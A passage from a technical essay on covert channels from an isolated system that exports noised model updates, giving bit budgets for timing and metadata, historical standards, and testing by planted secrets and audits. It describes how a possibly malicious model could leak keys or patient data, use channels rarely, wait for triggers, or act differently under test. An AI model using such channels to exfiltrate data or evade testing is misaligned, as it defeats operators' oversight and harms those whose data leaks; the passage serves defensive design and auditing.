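Engineers may object most to losing fault reports. With a fixed schedule and dummy updates, a sender that crashed a week ago still appears to deliver an update every hour. Staff inside the isolated network can read the full logs, as long as nobody takes the logs outside. Engineers outside can analyze the noised updates as much as they like without adding to the leak, for example by testing the model on public data. If the model stops improving, they can tell that something may be wrong, but they can't identify the fault.

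The gate could also send an alarm after every 1,000 slots, reporting only whether more than half of them held dummies. Each alarm carries at most one bit, so the sender gains at most 5 bits over 5,000 slots. But with one slot per hour, a crash could go unnoticed for about two months. Daily alarms would reveal a crash within a day and a half, though they could carry up to 208 bits over the same 5,000 slots, more than enough for a 128-bit key.

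## Adding the channels up and testing for them

The sender can use every open channel at once, so whether an operator can tolerate a daily alarm depends on what else the receiver can see. To bound the total, the operator lists everything the receiver can observe in a slot, counts how many values of each the receiver can tell apart, and adds the base-2 logarithms of those counts. For a noisy channel such as the payload, the operator adds the channel's capacity instead.

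### Listing the observables

Gligor's 1993 guide describes how operating-system developers made such lists. They drew a table with a row for each system operation and a column for each shared variable, and marked which operations could alter each variable and which could view it. A variable that one program can alter and another can view is a potential channel. The guide rejects improvised searches that outside evaluators can't repeat. For model updates, the operator can ask whether the sender can influence each observable and whether the receiver can see it.

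Acknowledgements can be an easily overlooked covert channel. Outsiders who send the isolated network a new model or a software patch usually want confirmation that it arrived, and whoever sends the confirmation may be able to influence its timing. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a partial remedy called the pump, a trusted buffer that stores incoming messages and acknowledges them itself, after a random delay based on how quickly the recipient has been responding. A gate could instead acknowledge messages at a fixed time.

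Some observables occur only once, such as the slot in which a run ends. Gligor calls a channel "transient" if it transfers a fixed amount of data and then disappears, and warns that such channels matter if the amount is large. The operator should add the amount to the total for the run.

The channels' bits can be added because the numbers of possible values multiply. With 64 possible step counts (6 bits) and 256 possible lengths (8 bits), the receiver can see at most 16,384 combinations, or 14 bits. If step count and length are linked, fewer combinations occur, and the sum is too high but still a safe upper bound.

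Adding up the channels separately can give too low a total if two noisy channels share the same noise. Suppose the gate holds an update and a separate status message for the same random delay of up to 10 hours. With a one-hour sending window, each arrival time alone carries about 0.1 bits. But the receiver can cancel the delay by subtracting one arrival time from the other, and the difference can carry 11.8 bits.

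### One update a day

Suppose an isolated system exports one update a day with z = 1 and has no defenses for its metadata. The limits from earlier sections give this budget.

| Observable | What the receiver can tell apart | Bits per update |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Clipped and noised numbers | 0.72 |
| Reported norm | 1,024 levels | 10 |
| Presence | Sent or skipped, with 10% of updates lost | 0.76 |
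| Time | 3,600 seconds in a one-hour window | 11.8 |
| Local steps | 64 counts | 6 |
| Length | 256 lengths | 8 |
| Total | | about 37 |

At this rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes a week to leak, and a one-gigabyte file takes about 590,000 years.

The total is somewhat too high, because a missing update has no time, norm or length to carry information. A sender that skips a day conveys less than one bit by doing so and loses about 36.5, so it conveys the most by never skipping. The network still loses a tenth of the updates, which reduces the capacity to about 33 bits a day. At that rate, sending the key takes nearly eight days.

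The figure of 0.76 bits for presence assumes that the network loses a tenth of the updates, but nobody guarantees that loss rate. Gligor's guide advises calculating a channel's maximum as if there were no noise or delay, which would raise the figure to one bit.

Fixing the release time closes the largest channel and removes 11.8 bits a day, but it only extends the time needed to leak the key from 7 days to 10. With only the payload and presence channels left, leaking the key takes about six months. Closing the presence channel as well leaves 0.72 bits a day and extends the time to about a year. Closing this small channel last therefore delays the leak by about six months, compared with three days for closing the largest channel first.

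### Short secrets and large files

The next table compares how long different secrets take to leak. Except for the entry with an error rate, each time is the shortest the limits allow.

| Secret | Bits | All metadata open | All metadata fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 1 | 1 day | 7 days, with a 0.4% chance of error |
| Diagnosis from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 1 day | 14 days |
| Encryption key | 256 | 7 days | 1 year |
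| Page of text (2,000 bytes) | 16,000 | 1.2 years | 61 years |
| One-gigabyte file | 8 billion | 590,000 years | 30 million years |

A medical archive is too large to be copied whole, even through fairly loosely controlled metadata. But the sender can still choose a particular fact to leak, such as one patient's diagnosis. Fixed metadata delays such a leak by only two weeks.

For short secrets, the operator therefore needs more than a low bit rate. The best protection is to keep them where the sender can't read them, for example by storing keys in separate hardware and removing patients' names before training. Replacing keys often also helps. At 0.72 bits a day, a sender could leak only about 22 bits of a key that lasts a month, leaving far too many possibilities to search. But replacing keys doesn't help if the sender can read the master key they are derived from.

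More noise helps too. Doubling z to 2 stretches the year to almost four.

### Limits per second

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers (the Orange Book), graded covert channels by speed. It classed anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It classed channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to audit the use of any channel faster than one bit in 10 seconds.

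The daily export leaks at most 0.0004 bits per second, about 1/230 of the rate at which the guideline recommends auditing, but that is enough to leak an encryption key every week.

Millen (1999), in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, points out that the terminals in question were teletypes, and asks how long a 512-bit key would stay secret at one bit per second. A channel at that rate would leak the whole key in about eight and a half minutes. The only evidence he could report that anyone had used covert channels outside the laboratory was a one-word answer, "yes", that Bob Morris had given at a workshop.

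The government's own guide, written by Gligor, also states that no specific policy justified the limits, and it gives two examples of why the right limit depends on the data. The first is a collection of up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. The guide considers a channel of 10,000 bits per second a negligible threat here, because it would leak only 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and running it for longer would make detection likely.

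The second example is a 64-bit key that stays in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, the slowest rate that the Orange Book recommends auditing, the key leaks in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before all of it leaks. The suitable limits in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

The criteria also neither required nor recommended that developers add up the rates of separate channels, so ten channels of 0.9 bits per second could each count as acceptable while together leaking 9 bits per second. Gligor recommends considering the combined rate anyway.

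Moskowitz and Kang object to relying on capacity alone, since it is a long-run average. They describe a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one clock tick, the second two, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate keeps falling toward zero, but it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. They propose a "small message criterion" that specifies the length of message that may get through, in what time and with what accuracy. For the daily export with fixed metadata, an operator could state that a receiver can learn a yes-or-no answer with at most 84% accuracy in a day and 99.6% in a week. Those limits are easier to judge against a particular secret than 0.72 bits.

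In newer federal guidance, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls for an analysis of possible covert channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth. Optional additions include reducing that bandwidth to a value the organization chooses. According to the document, eliminating covert channels completely, especially timing channels, usually reduces performance significantly. A system that exports once a day can avoid much of that loss because it can wait for a fixed release time.

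### A weekly budget for an untrusted model

*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) gives an example of a stated budget. It proposes an advertising system that guesses a website visitor's professional background inside the browser and gives advertisers only a coarse label. The model that makes the guess changes every week and is too large to review, so the design treats it as potentially malicious and runs it in a sealed part of the browser with no network access.

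The label has four parts: size of employer (4 values), seniority (5), job function (10) and industry (20). Without noise, the 4,000 combinations could carry 12 bits. A few hundred lines of trusted code between the model and the network randomize each part the same way ScalarDP randomizes an update's length, sometimes replacing the model's choice with another value. At ε = 3, the code keeps the model's choice of employer size 87% of the time and its choice of industry 51% of the time. With this noise, the four parts have capacities of 1.24, 1.34, 1.45 and 1.26 bits, respectively. The code releases at most one label per site per week, so the stated limit is the sum of these, about 5.3 bits per site per week. The daily export with fixed metadata has almost the same limit, at 5.0 bits a week.

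The limit covers only the label. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that timing side channels remain, though a signal sent that way would have to pass through the trusted code to reach anyone outside. The proof also assumes that a noised label always comes out. If the model could leave part of the label blank by failing, the receiver could read the blank as an extra value. Filling the blank with a random value would fix this, just as a dummy update does for a missing update.

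A more serious problem is that the average over many weeks can exceed the weekly limit. The trusted code always replaces a given value in the same way for the same visitor and site, which stops observers from averaging away the noise in an honest label over repeated visits. But a malicious model could send the four employer sizes in an agreed order during the first four weeks, and the receiver would learn the replacement for each. If all four replacements are different, that part of the label then carries 2 bits a week instead of 1.24.

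The long-run average across all four parts is about 10 bits a week, roughly twice the stated limit. Learning what happens to all 20 industries would take 20 weeks, and the visitor's identifier and the browser's stored secret would both have to last that long. A gate that draws fresh noise for every update doesn't have this weakness.

### Planting secrets

A calculated budget covers only the channels the operator has listed, so the operator also needs tests. The most direct test is to run the sender with different planted secrets, such as two random keys hidden in otherwise identical data, using the same hardware, software and random seeds, and compare everything the receiver could observe. Lengths, step counts and other fields that the gate is supposed to fix must match exactly, and any difference that reliably changes with the secret reveals a channel.

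Arrival times vary even when no secret is leaking, so testing them takes many runs. Suppose the secret shifts the release by 1 millisecond and ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The tester needs about 1,600 runs with each secret for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

An ordinary sender may never do anything unusual during a test, so the tester should also replace it with a program that deliberately submits nothing, stops halfway through an update, misses the deadline, or sends infinite values or vectors of the wrong length. If the gate works, the receiver sees the same metadata in every case.

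Gligor's guide says testing always requires measurements after the defenses are in place, even if the original limits were engineering estimates. It calls for measuring bandwidth on a quiet machine, where the receiver has the best conditions. NIST suggests measuring in the live environment, where the results may be very different. Operators should do both, since the live network may contain a log or a router that the laboratory didn't have.

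### Audits as bit transmission

A privacy audit checks a differentially private algorithm by trying to guess which of two datasets it used. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats each guess as an attempt to receive one bit through a noisy channel. The auditor draws a random string of bits and uses each bit to decide which of two made-up records, called canaries, goes into the data. The auditor then runs the algorithm, guesses the bits from its output and counts the errors. A claimed privacy guarantee implies a minimum error rate, so too few errors refute the claim.

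The same method works for a gate. At z = 1, a receiver deciding between two equally likely messages must be wrong at least 16% of the time. If the tester plants 100 random bits, one per update, and the receiver gets fewer than 10 wrong, the tester can reject the claimed noise level with 95% confidence. If the claim is that the metadata carries no information, the expected error rate is 50%, and the tester can reject the claim at the same confidence if the receiver gets 41 or fewer wrong.

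A large number of errors proves much less, because a bad receiver makes many errors whatever the channel carries. An audit can therefore show that a leak is at least a certain size, but not that it is no larger. To check that the test works, the tester can run it on a gate with a deliberate fault, such as half the intended noise. A good receiver should then make only two or three errors in 100.

Older audits ran the algorithm thousands of times. Newer ones save time by planting many canaries in a single run, but the canaries can interfere with one another. Xiang and colleagues show that independent transmissions give better results, and recommend avoiding interference wherever possible. When testing a gate, the tester can do this by restarting the sender before each planted bit. But restarting erases the sender's memory, so the tester also needs some uninterrupted runs to find signals that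 build up over several slots.

Weak channels take a long time to find. If the receiver misreads a planted bit 49% of the time, the tester needs about 15,000 planted bits for an 80% chance of noticing the channel. Those planted bits could deliver only about 4 bits of information. A tester who knew the sender's code would therefore usually notice a steadily used channel by the time it had leaked a few bits of information, but the tester has to guess the code.

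### Why a clean test is not proof

A sender can use its channel only occasionally. In the daily export without metadata defenses, seven updates are enough to send a 256-bit key. A sender that behaved normally in the other 4,993 of 5,000 slots would probably pass any test of a few hundred slots. It could also wait for a particular date, or for a record that appears only in the real data. If it waits for a specific 64-bit number, a tester who tries a million numbers a second would need nearly 600,000 years to try them all.

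*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) studies a general version of this problem, in which a verifier can run an algorithm but can't see inside it. The paper proves that any privacy guarantee the verifier can check efficiently is weak enough for an attacker to break efficiently. Checking the strong guarantees that people usually want takes an infeasible number of runs, even if the verifier has an untrusted description of the algorithm. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate an algorithm's level of pure differential privacy (δ = 0) without assumptions.

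Monitoring the live system has similar limits. Gligor's guide points out that a sender can encrypt its message first, which makes it look like noise in the logs. Only a constant stream of zeros or ones clearly contains no message. Logs may show that the metadata varies, but an auditor often can't tell from them whether the variation encodes anything.

Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the algorithm's owner must provide more information or access. A gate makes the second option practical, because the operator can show reviewers the gate's code without having to understand the sender. If the code sets the length, release time and every other field from values fixed before the run, those fields are the same for every possible sender, including one that can tell when it is being tested.

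Computer scientists call this property noninterference, meaning that nothing the sender does can change what the receiver sees. Here it applies to the metadata, while the noise limits what the sender can convey through the payload. According to Gligor's guide, proofs of noninterference are impractical for large systems with many shared variables and better suited to showing that a trusted process is isolated. A gate with one input buffer and one output message is a good candidate for such a proof.

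Software can check some privacy proofs automatically. One tool, CheckDP, takes an algorithm's source code and claimed privacy level and produces either a proof or a counterexample. Xiang and colleagues note that some of these tools can't handle algorithms that form part of a larger program, or guarantees with δ above zero, which Gaussian noise requires.

A proof about the code also doesn't cover the hardware, where arithmetic is inexact and instruction times vary. Planted-secret tests are most useful for checking what the proof leaves out. For example, they can measure whether releases stay on schedule while the sender puts the machine under heavy load.
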